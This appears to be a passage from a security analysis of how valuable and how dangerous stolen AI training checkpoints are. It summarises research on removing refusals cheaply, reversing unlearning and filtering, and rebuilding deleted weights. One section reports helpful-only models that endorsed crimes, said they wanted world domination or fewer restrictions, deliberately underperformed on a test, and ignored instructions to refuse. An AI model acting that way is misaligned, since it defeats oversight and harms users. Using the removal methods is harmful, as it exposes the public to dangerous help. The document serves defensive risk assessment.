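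More recent figures suggest a similar gap. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137. Some of o3's advantage may come from other changes, such as spending longer on each answer. Even so, a thief who stole only the base model behind such a system would get much less capability than its users do.

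Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that the best scores on its index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, around the time the leading developers turned to reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with reinforcement learning causing the speedup, although other improvements over the same period could account for part of it.

### Could a thief add the missing abilities?

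A base model is worth much less than the finished version if a thief cannot repeat the post-training, but only slightly less if the thief can do so cheaply. DeepSeek's costs suggest that post-training can be cheap. Training R1-Zero took 512 processors about 198 hours, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour. The full R1 project, including R1-Zero and the creation of training data, cost $294,000. That is about 5 percent of the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for the final training run of the underlying model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues quote the $5.6 million figure but warn that it excludes earlier research and experiments. A thief would also have to pay for engineers and failed attempts.

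It may be possible to match the results of reinforcement learning for less. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared base models token by token with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Their top choices differed at only 1 to 4 percent of positions, and the trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's top five. The researchers built a simpler method that adjusts the model only where it is uncertain. Using a few dozen problems and minutes on a single processor, this method matched or beat full reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks, at about a thousandth of the cost.

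If this held for every kind of ability, a late base model would be worth nearly as much to a competent thief as the release model. But Akgül and colleagues tested only mathematics, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and their method learns only from problems that the base model already sometimes solves. Programs can also check mathematical answers more easily than they can check a laboratory protocol or a plan for a long network intrusion. When DeepSeek trained a model using a second model's helpfulness scores, too much training taught the first model to exploit the scoring, and its results on programming problems fell while its reward kept rising.

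The checkpoint also has to be mature for reinforcement learning to improve it much. Chang and colleagues applied the same post-training to checkpoints from different points in OLMo 3 7B's pretraining. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the 10 percent checkpoint and 20.3 points to the last one, while instruction tuning added between 3.4 and 5.4 points whichever checkpoint they started from. Other surface behaviour is just as easy to add early. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a light fine-tuning that taught a Pythia model to answer in at least 39 of 40 writing systems, starting from a checkpoint only 2.1 billion tokens into training.

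A thief can therefore make almost any checkpoint respond like an assistant, but can add strong reasoning with little further training only if the checkpoint is a late one. In mathematics and programming, the keeper should assume that a capable thief could close much of the gap between a late base model and the release model. The gap is probably harder to close for abilities that are hard to check automatically, though no one has published a test of this on a stolen or frontier model.

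### What the training state adds

Stealing the full training state instead of the weights alone saves a thief little computing power. Restarting without the optimizer values took the K2 Team only about 0.2 percent of the run's steps. A thief able to move 14 TB unnoticed could take either the full state of one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model or the weights of seven checkpoints.

When the developer saved the checkpoint can matter more. A thief who wants to train the model on a lot of new data may prefer a checkpoint from before the learning rate fell. *Survey of Optimizers* explains that many developers keep the rate steady for most of the run so that they can return to such a checkpoint and finish it in different ways. Other developers lower the rate along a curve that depends on the planned length of training. Those runs are easier to continue smoothly with the developer's settings,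 which training software often saves alongside the optimizer values.

### What a series reveals about the developer's methods

A thief can also study checkpoints to learn how the developer trains its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, and a long series reveals more because the thief can compare one checkpoint with the next. Running every checkpoint on the same text reproduces the loss curve of the training run. Testing the checkpoints by subject may show when the developer changed the training data, and how far the weights move between checkpoints gives clues to the learning rate.

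Logs and configuration files remove much of this guesswork. They may list the learning rates, batch sizes and data mixture, as well as settings that failed. A rival cannot simply look these up because, as Ajroldi and colleagues found, published rules for choosing such settings differ substantially between studies, and it is unclear how well they transfer to other data and architectures. A developer has to run many experiments to find good settings, and a thief would get the results without running them. *Universal scaling law* (2026) proposes a formula for predicting the loss at any point in a run and at any scale, so a stolen loss curve might help a thief plan larger runs.

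Developers treat this kind of information as valuable. Kaplan writes that developers rarely share data on their losses. OpenAI and Anthropic published some in late 2026, but only as a trend from one model to the next. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could "accelerate other AI developers".

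Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that methods can be worth more than any single model because, although stolen weights provide a model that works immediately, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. By catching up, a thief whose methods were a year behind could in principle get nearly three times as much from the same processors. That advantage shrinks as others make the same discoveries. Using it requires computing power, data and skilled staff, but a thief without them could sell the information. A keeper can limit the loss by storing logs and configurations apart from the weights, under different access rights, so that one theft does not yield both.

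### Ranking checkpoints by their value to a thief

The ranking below starts at 1, the most valuable, and assumes that all the checkpoints come from one leading model. It does not account for refusal training, whose absence can make a base or helpful-only model more attractive than its abilities alone suggest.

| What the thief takes | Little computing power | A great deal of computing power |
|---|---|---|
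| Whole series, with logs and configurations | Same as its best checkpoint, plus any resale value | 1 |
| Release model or a late post-training checkpoint | 1 | 2 |
| Base model after mid-training | 2 | 3 |
| Last checkpoint before mid-training | 3 | 4 |
| Checkpoint from halfway through pretraining | 4 | 5 |
| Checkpoint from the first tenth of pretraining | 5 | 6 |

For a thief with little computing power, value drops steeply below the top-ranked checkpoint. The thief may be able to rent enough hardware to run the model and fine-tune it lightly, but cannot finish pretraining or repeat large-scale reinforcement learning. A checkpoint from halfway through pretraining may be less useful to this thief than a finished model that anyone can download.

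For a thief with abundant computing power, places 2 to 5 are much closer in value. Completing a half-trained model in the Chinchilla example took one-eighth of the original computing power, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took far less than its pretraining. Only the earliest checkpoints are nearly worthless, since most of the training remains. The top place is the least certain. A rival with equally good models may want only the logs and configurations, while a state with many processors but weaker methods might gain more at first from the release model.

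## How much worse it is to lose a base or helpful-only model

A helpful-only model answers harmful requests that the release model refuses, so losing it looks much worse. But a thief who has the release model's weights can change them until the model stops refusing. The comparison that matters is therefore with the release model after that work:

added danger = harm from a stolen helpful-only model − harm from a stolen release model after the thief has removed its refusals

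How much more dangerous it is to lose a helpful-only model than one trained to refuse depends on who has the file. The added danger is close to zero if the thief can remove the refusals completely, cheaply and without damaging the model. If the thief can't remove them at all, the added danger is the full difference between having a model that complies and having one that refuses. Losing a base model may be less dangerous than losing the model trained to refuse, because a base model lacks the abilities that post-training adds.

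Stealing a base or helpful-only model adds little harm if anyone can download an equally capable model that does not refuse. Many such models exist. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that people have used one free tool for removing guardrails to create more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads, according to what the tool's maker told the Financial Times. In May, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) put open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The Irish Times article reports that open models have historically narrowed the gap with the leading closed ones within six to 12 months.

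A lag of that length can still leave a large difference in ability. In July, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5 (Hadley, *Guardrails Under Test*, 2026). A stolen frontier model would therefore still have given an attacker abilities that open models lacked. A checkpoint that open models have already overtaken adds little danger in any form.

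### Evidence that thieves can remove refusals

The best-known early result comes from *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), which used one processor and less than $200 to remove the refusals from what was then the most capable open model. On the team's own set of 783 harmful requests, refusals fell from 78.9 to 0.4 percent. The model's scores on two general tests rose by 0.01, so the change did no damage that those tests could detect. The team counted refusals by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases, which shows that the model had stopped declining but not that its answers were correct.

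Removing safeguards remains cheap on much stronger models. In April 2026, researchers from Constellation, Brown University and several other institutions published an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open model with abilities in sensitive fields similar to those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They spent less than $500 on computing, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* (2026). Another summary, *Automated draft from LLL*, adds that about ten hours of work cut the model's refusals from 100 to 5 percent and left its core abilities intact. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

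*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran a much broader test, using nine tampering methods on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Six methods retrained the model on harmful data. Two retrained it on harmless data, as a customer might, to see whether refusals weakened by accident. The last disturbed the model's internal signals while it ran, without changing its weights. For each model and method, the team searched 40 settings for the most harmful result, rejecting any that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth.

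A separate program scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Under the most effective tampering, every model scored above 0.74, and the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the 21 models had defences meant to make refusals permanent, and the team added seven more defences to three models. None of these defences withstood the full range of tampering while keeping the model useful. The defence that lowered the worst-case score most, by 0.12, also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18.

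In early runs on two larger models, scores reached 0.88 at 32 billion parameters and 0.93 at 70 billion, so size alone gave no protection in that range. Frontier models are many times larger, and Hadley writes that removing refusals gets harder with size and can degrade the biggest models. But Hadley also writes that researchers have demonstrated it on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, so a keeper can't count on scale to preserve a stolen model's refusals.

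### How much ability a thief loses

Removing refusals can damage a model, and the damage depends on the method. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared two methods on six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. One retrains the model on data that includes harmful examples, and the other edits the weights without training.

| Result across the six models | Retraining | Direct editing |
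|---|---|---|
| Average loss of general ability | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| Change in false answers to factual questions | +8.9 points | +3.6 points |
| Change in inaccurate summaries | +41.2 points | −1.7 points |
| Harmful requests still refused | 22 to 51% | 10 to 71% |

The 2.2 percent average combines different results for two kinds of model. After direct editing, the three ordinary assistants lost only 0.3 percent of their ability, while the three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost 4.0 percent. The best current systems are reasoning models, so the higher figure is the safer estimate.

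The remaining refusals are a larger obstacle than the lost ability. Even if a thief had picked the more effective method for each model, the models would still have refused between 10 and 35 percent of harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues removed refusals more completely by searching through many settings, which suggests that persistence matters more than the choice of method. A careless thief can also ruin the model's abilities. When the team searched only for the most harmful-seeming answers and ignored ability, one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 59 to 18 percent on the knowledge test.

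Some side effects of direct editing do not show up in ordinary benchmarks. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave two families of models a decision task that contained nothing to refuse, before and after editing. The original models made 10,800 decisions without a single refusal. After editing, both families became more optimistic, gave longer justifications and used fewer words of uncertainty. Expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. A criminal relying on an edited model for a plan could get worse advice without noticing, although the study did not test such plans.

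The most skilled attackers can avoid most of these losses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss model before its weights were released. They simulated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They brought refusals close to zero while keeping the model's general ability, then trained it further in biology and hacking. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than human experts. The retrained version still did worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

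Wallace and colleagues compared their altered gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, a stronger OpenAI model. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest, while an outside group's tests found the two about equal. This is the closest public experiment to a theft by a state or a rival laboratory, and it suggests that refusals would hardly hinder such a thief. It does not directly measure the added danger of losing a helpful-only model, because the team did not compare the altered model with a gpt-oss that had never learned to refuse. The team also used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which a criminal group would not have.

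### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, put a number on what refusal training holds back. The researchers, from the non-profit FAR.AI, studied five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Ideally, they would have asked each model for help with a weapon and had experts mark the answers, but they knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be dangerous. They measured two simpler things and multiplied them:

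effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of open-ended requests about biological weapons that the model answers. The safety gap is the score after someone removes the model's refusals, minus the score before.

Accuracy rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing refusals hardly changed it. The original models usually complied less than 5 percent of the time, while the altered ones complied up to 95 percent of the time. The original models therefore scored below 0.05 at every size except 70 billion parameters, where the original complied more often. The altered models' scores rose with their accuracy. If all the altered models complied 95 percent of the time, the smallest would score 0.52 and the largest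 0.81, and the safety gap would widen from about 0.50 to about 0.77.

The score is only a rough measure of danger. A model that guessed among the four options and never refused would score 0.25 without any relevant knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that the score is too high if a model does worse on real harmful requests than on exam questions. The widening gap is more reliable than any single score, and the same pattern appeared in a second family of models, Qwen 2.5.

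The safety gap equals the added danger of losing a helpful-only model only for someone who cannot remove refusals. The two are easy to confuse, and FAR.AI's own summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, even uses "helpful-only" for models whose refusals someone has removed, which implies that they are as good as a developer's own helpful-only models. The table below compares the gap with the added danger for a model with 85 percent accuracy, assuming that the helpful-only model and a release model with its refusals removed both comply 95 percent of the time, and that Halloran's losses of ability reduce accuracy in proportion.

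| Model in the recipient's hands | Accuracy × compliance | Score | Added danger of a helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 0.85 × 0.95 | 0.81 | – |
| Release, refusals removed with a 2.2% loss | 0.83 × 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Release, refusals removed with a 13.4% loss | 0.74 × 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Release, refusals intact | 0.85 × 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

These numbers combine results from different models, so only their order of size is informative. A skilled thief gains 0.02 from the helpful-only file and an unskilled one gains 0.77, nearly forty times as much. Leftover refusals matter more than lost ability here too. With the better of Halloran's two methods, models still refused 23 percent of requests on average. If the altered release model refused that often, the skilled thief's gain would rise from 0.02 to about 0.17.

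### Who cannot remove refusals

The case for guarding helpful-only models more closely therefore depends on how likely they are to reach people who could not make one themselves. An unskilled person who finds a leaked file is the obvious example. Free tools have lowered the skill needed to make a helpful-only model, but they work on popular open models whose design the toolmakers already know. A leaked frontier model might have an unfamiliar architecture and come without the software to run it.

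That same person probably could not run the model at all, because even when compressed, a trillion-parameter model is far too large for a home computer. Hadley calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", since it disappears once someone with servers offers the model to others. But anyone able to host such a model can probably also remove its refusals, and doing so once is enough for all their customers. After a public leak, an unskilled person is therefore likely to encounter a version of the release model that no longer refuses.

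How much a helpful-only file adds to a public leak depends on how long it takes to remove a model's safeguards. The maker of the free tool told the Financial Times that he had removed them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, and Hadley writes that large open models have lost theirs within days. A leaked helpful-only model would spare its users that delay, and perhaps the loss of a few percent of ability that comes with removal. The delay gives a developer some time to warn the authorities or get a software flaw fixed, but it is short compared with the years for which the weights will circulate.

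The added danger of losing a helpful-only model rather than a release model lasts longer when the file stays private. Suppose an employee passes a small, compressed helpful-only model to a friend who can run it but not alter it. A release model given to the same friend would keep its refusals, because no one with the skill to remove them would have the file. Small helpful-only models therefore deserve more care than their modest abilities suggest, since they are the ones an individual could use.

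Refusals also limit insiders who can send requests to a model on the company's servers but cannot copy or retrain it. They cannot remove the release model's refusals, and the company's filters may also apply to their requests. But if a team has loaded a helpful-only model for testing, anyone who can query it can get the same answers a thief would get from a stolen copy. The company can protect against this by controlling who can load and query the model, but not by encrypting the stored file.

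Intact refusals are a weaker barrier than the FAR.AI figures suggest. Hadley describes a pilot test of 27 models, mostly open ones, on tasks useful to terrorists. About a third of nearly 2,500 answers gave real help, although the testers asked each question only once and did not try to trick the model. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when the testers gave research as their purpose instead of an intent to cause harm. Two models that had already lost their refusals complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. By this measure, a persistent insider would get substantial help from many release models, but a helpful-only model would still comply at least twice as often.

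### Why a base model is a different case

A base model has had no refusal training either, but it is much harder to use. A question may produce an answer, a list of similar questions or an imitation of a web forum. Getting consistent help from it takes carefully built prompts or further training. Before any tampering, Hossain and colleagues gave a Mistral base model a score of 0.31 and an instruction-tuned Mistral model 0.64. Based on their reading of the answers, they attributed the base model's low score to its poor grasp of instructions.

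A little fine-tuning can teach a base model to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. Lermen and colleagues note that in 2023 people were already making unrestricted assistants this way from the Llama 2 base model. Those assistants refused slightly more often than the chat model Lermen's team had altered, but still complied with most harmful requests.

Starting from the base model does not reliably give a more compliant result. Hossain and colleagues found that tampering made base versions of Qwen3 somewhat more harmful than the finished versions, with average scores of 0.84 and 0.76 at 4 billion parameters. In the Llama 3 family, the finished models became more harmful, mainly because they gave better answers. In a 2026 study from MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which both train AI safety researchers, some base models began refusing harmful requests after instruction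 tuning on only mathematics.

A thief choosing between the two files would usually take the release model, because removing its refusals costs a few hundred dollars, while a base model still needs all of its post-training. For most thieves, a base model is therefore less dangerous than the release model. The main exception is a laboratory that does its own post-training, which may prefer a base model as a cleaner starting point. Losing both files is somewhat worse than losing one, since the thief can then choose.

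### Flaws in helpful-only models

The comparison so far assumes that a helpful-only model does whatever its user asks. The same 2026 study tested that assumption on helpful-only versions of three Claude models and one Qwen model, and on a second Qwen model whose refusals had been removed by direct editing.

The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. When users questioned them afterwards, Sonnet 4.5 and one of the Qwen models often expressed regret for harmful answers they had given. A thief who stole a model like that Sonnet version would have to remove the remaining refusals, which is the work a helpful-only model is supposed to save.

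Others showed misalignment, meaning that they pursued or endorsed aims nobody had asked for. The helpful-only Qwen model was the worst. It recommended crimes in reply to innocent questions and said it wanted world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave similar replies much less often, and usually said it wanted fewer restrictions. Most of the models also supported users who described delusions. When a good score on an arithmetic test would have interfered with a goal the testers had given it, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly more often than the ordinary version.

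The study also found that most of the models kept helping with harmful requests even when the developer's instructions told them to refuse, although they could follow other instructions. This would not matter to a thief, but it matters to the company, which cannot make a helpful-only model safe to share by adding an instruction to refuse.

The flaws do little to reduce the difference in risk between the two stolen files. When the researchers trained ordinary models to comply, using a simple method a thief might choose, those models had many of the same flaws. More careful training, based on a written description of the character the model should have, reduced the misalignment and the regret while keeping compliance high. Developers have good reason to use this training, since safety tests give misleading results when a helpful-only model refuses or underperforms. But fixing the flaws also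 makes the file more useful to a thief, so the keeper should then reassess it.

### The added danger for four actors

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence. They compare each file with the baseline in the release column, which is the release model after the actor has removed its refusals as far as they can. They apply to a frontier model well ahead of open models, and don't account for any dangerous knowledge that later training removed from the release model.

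| Actor | Base model | Helpful-only model | Release model (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled recipient | **Little or none.** It does not follow instructions reliably, and the recipient cannot train it to. | **Large** if the file is small enough to run and stays private. **Small** after a public leak, because others soon share an altered release model. | Refuses most harmful requests, though rewording gets past some refusals. |
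| Criminal group | **Negative.** It is less capable than the release model and takes more work to make useful. | **Small to moderate.** It saves hours or days of work, some lost ability and some leftover refusals. | The group can remove most refusals for a few hundred dollars, with some risk of damage. |
| Insider with query access | **Moderate.** It has no trained refusals, but useful answers take skilful prompting. | **Large.** It answers at once, and the insider has no other way to get a model that does not refuse. | The insider cannot retrain it, so its refusals stay in place, often with filters as well. |
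| State or rival laboratory | **Usually negative.** It may be worth more to a laboratory that wants to apply its own post-training. | **Very small.** It saves a little time and computing. | Experts can bring refusals close to zero and keep the model's general ability. |

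## Checkpoints that still contain what later training removed

The ratings above assume that the release model still has the knowledge it gained in pretraining, since refusal training leaves it in place. Some developers also try to produce a release model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. A thief gains little by removing such a model's refusals, because the model can't give useful answers on the subject without further training on it.

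Developers can limit a model's dangerous knowledge in two ways. Data filtering removes documents about the dangerous subject from the training data. Unlearning further trains a model to try to remove knowledge it already has. RMU, a common unlearning method, adjusts the weights so that text on the target subject produces random internal signals, while the model processes other text much as before. Unlearning always leaves earlier checkpoints that contain the knowledge, whereas filtering from the start of training does not.

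### What filtering achieves

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They tried to filter out biology related to bioweapons but harmless enough to study openly. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the mid-training documents. A gentler filter sent the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

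On a test that stopped the models from comparing the four possible answers, the strict filter lowered the score from 36.3 to 24.4 percent, about what guessing would give. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the score fell only from 43.0 to 35.4 percent, so the model either still had some relevant knowledge or was good at ruling out wrong answers. The average on four general tests barely changed, from 56.1 to 55.5 percent.

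The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps. O'Brien writes that the models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. The safeguards that the team had added to other models after pretraining failed far sooner. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal signals on the target subject, and training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo it.

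Filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and they did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language.

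### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a mostly harmless document can contain a few revealing sentences. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text would have needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computation to match the token-filtered model's weak medical performance, and about one-thirtieth to match the document-filtered model's. Compared with the unlearning method RMU, restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning after token filtering and 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

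Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a smaller advantage for token filtering. In their models of about a billion parameters, it took 2.2 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, compared with nearly nine times in Rathi and Radford's largest model. They then combined document filtering with a step, taken every 50 steps during pretraining, that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Undoing this combination took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering alone, compared with only 1.5 times when RMU was applied after filtering. Even so, fine-tuning on 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01 percent of the amount used in pretraining, was enough to restore the model's performance on medical papers.

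Filtering was less durable in models trained on protein sequences than in those trained on text. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models performed worse on viral proteins, while their other abilities were almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored nearly all the lost performance for at most $79 of computing.

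*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that Wallace's team found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, a widely used OpenAI language model, as well. It concludes that filtering out a whole field of science can work but that filtering narrower topics has not, and that results may depend on details developers rarely publish.

Computing power is therefore a weak barrier to restoring filtered knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. That is probably too low for a full reversal, because it is based on a fine-tuning run that did not bring the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered one. But at the same team's hardware prices, fine-tuning on 305 million tokens would cost about $6,000 even for a model that used a trillion parameters on every token.

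Suitable data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues report that their biology dataset came from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. But a developer that filters its training data may already have such a collection in the documents its filter rejected. Whoever keeps those files should guard them as closely as a hazardous checkpoint, because a thief who took them with the release model would have both the model and the data needed to restore the missing knowledge.

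### Does unlearning last?

Most unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that the unlearning method RMU had suppressed. Another technique, which changed no weights, brought the model's score on hazardous biology back to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which fine-tuning recovered more than 88 percent of the supposedly removed knowledge, and warns that harmless fine-tuning can undo unlearning by accident.

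Compressing an unlearned model can also restore the removed knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses compression as one of three recovery tests because unlearning may change the weights so slightly that rounding them cancels the change. A keeper should therefore test a compressed copy of an unlearned model before recording the model as safe.

Newer methods do better in limited tests. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on a tenth of the removed data, and the best version stayed close to a model that had never been trained on any of that data. A thief could use far more data and training, so the result does not show that unlearned knowledge is permanently removed.

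### Why a stronger safeguard makes old checkpoints matter more

A thief who steals a checkpoint from before the removal does not have to undo it. The better the removal works, the more this helps the thief. The older checkpoint could save $100 or a year of expert work, depending on what it would take to restore the knowledge in the release model.

Suppose a vault that already holds the release model has a 1 percent chance of a breach each year. The theft of an older checkpoint, equally capable but with the dangerous knowledge intact, would cause 100 units of harm. A thief with only the release model could cause 95 units if the safeguard is weak and 20 if it is strong.

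| Expected harm per year | Weak safeguard | Strong safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Vault holds only the release model | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Vault also holds the older checkpoint | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding the older checkpoint increases the expected harm by about 5 percent with the weak safeguard and fivefold with the strong one. Keeping that checkpoint in this vault cancels the safeguard's entire benefit there. The safeguard is still worth having because it protects every copy of the release model stored elsewhere, including those on the servers that handle user requests.

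The older checkpoint is usually less capable than the release model, which narrows the difference. Which column applies also depends on the thief. A state laboratory with its own biologists and data could probably restore much of the removed knowledge, so the safeguard is closer to weak against such a thief. A criminal group without suitable data would gain more from the older file.

The earlier rating of helpful-only models also changes if a developer splits the run and then applies unlearning only to the release branch. The helpful-only model then keeps the knowledge and has no refusals, so its added danger is no longer very small, even for a state, and it may be the most dangerous file in the archive.

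### Early and late removal compared

If a training run has ninety pretraining checkpoints, the number that are hazardous depends mainly on when the developer began removing dangerous knowledge. If the developer filtered the data from the start of pretraining, none of the ninety contains much of that knowledge beyond what the filter missed. If the developer applied unlearning after pretraining, all ninety may contain it. The most hazardous is usually the last checkpoint before unlearning, because it still has the dangerous knowledge and has had the most training. The earliest checkpoints are much less useful to a thief (see the section on their value).

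Rathi and Radford found that waiting until 40 percent of the way through training to start filtering made it about ten times less effective. With that delay in the ninety-milestone run, the first 36 checkpoints would come from unfiltered training, and the later ones would keep part of what the model had learned from the unfiltered data.

In *DETER*, starting the suppression steps later made the finished model harder to retrain, but left every checkpoint saved before then with only the filter to protect it. This trade-off shrinks as models grow. At 521 million parameters, suppression from the first step kept about 85 percent of the resistance to retraining gained by starting 60 percent of the way through training, and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. The early start looks better for a developer that keeps many checkpoints.

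A third design keeps the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that can be removed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds small modules to a model and directs most of what the model learns about chosen subjects into them. The developer can then offer the public a version without a given module and offer approved users a version with it. The developer has to treat the archived module as hazardous by itself, even though it is a small fraction of the model's size.

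| When and how the developer removed the knowledge | Hazardous files |
|---|---|
| Filtering from the first token | Any unfiltered model trained for comparison, and the rejected documents |
| Filtering from 40 percent of pretraining | Checkpoints from before the filter, and to a lesser degree those after it |
| Filtering throughout, suppression from 60 percent | Mainly the rejected documents; checkpoints from the first 60 percent are easier to retrain than later ones |
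| Unlearning after pretraining | All pretraining checkpoints, the base model, and any branch that skipped unlearning |
| Detachable modules | The modules, and every copy with one attached |

Casper and colleagues point out that a filter's failure may become clear only at the end of a long training run, so a developer may not know until then which row applies. If the developer then turns to unlearning, earlier checkpoints still contain the hazardous knowledge, even though the registry lists them as filtered. The registry should therefore record both the filter used and what tests found in each checkpoint.

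The models released with *Deep Ignorance* show how easily a safeguarded model and its unprotected versions end up together. Four of the 18 models listed were trained on unfiltered data. Two of those have circuit breaking, and the other two are the same model without it and an earlier checkpoint. Anyone who wants the knowledge that circuit breaking suppresses can download the version without it. This does little harm because the models are weaker than other open ones, but keeping both versions in a frontier developer's archive would defeat the safeguard if the archive were stolen.

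### Can someone rebuild a deleted checkpoint?

A deleted base model can sometimes be recovered from its fine-tuned versions. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) demonstrates this for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral language model and the image generator Stable Diffusion, recovering the original weights of each almost exactly. The method requires several versions of the same original made with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that makes only simple changes to the weights. It does not apply to a single model that has been through full-scale post-training.

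In August 2025, the researcher Jack Morris turned the smaller gpt-oss model, of which OpenAI had released only the post-trained version, into something close to a base model. Morris told critics that he had recovered the base model's pattern of outputs "with some error", but not its weights (VentureBeat, 2025). The modified model sometimes still answered like a polite assistant.

Anyone who deletes a base model but keeps a dozen lightly fine-tuned versions may still have enough to rebuild it. Even one later model may keep much of the base model's behaviour. Deleting the base model is most useful when the later model lacks something it had, as when the developer retrains without certain data, because neither rebuilding the base model nor using a later one can recover knowledge that no surviving file contains.

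An old checkpoint can also reveal more to a thief who has the newer model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without a set of documents, then tried to extract the removed text. For one small model, they used the first half of each passage to recover the rest exactly in 10.1 percent of cases with the older version, 0.4 percent with the newer version, and 22.4 percent with both. The experiment concerns memorised text, such as patient records, and not the ability to do something dangerous. For an archive of models trained on private data, the result is a strong reason not to keep an older version once a cleaner one has replaced it.

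### What auditors need from the older checkpoint

An auditor checking a removal needs to know what the model could do before. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* measures forgetting by comparing accuracy on the same questions:

forgetting = 1 − accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before

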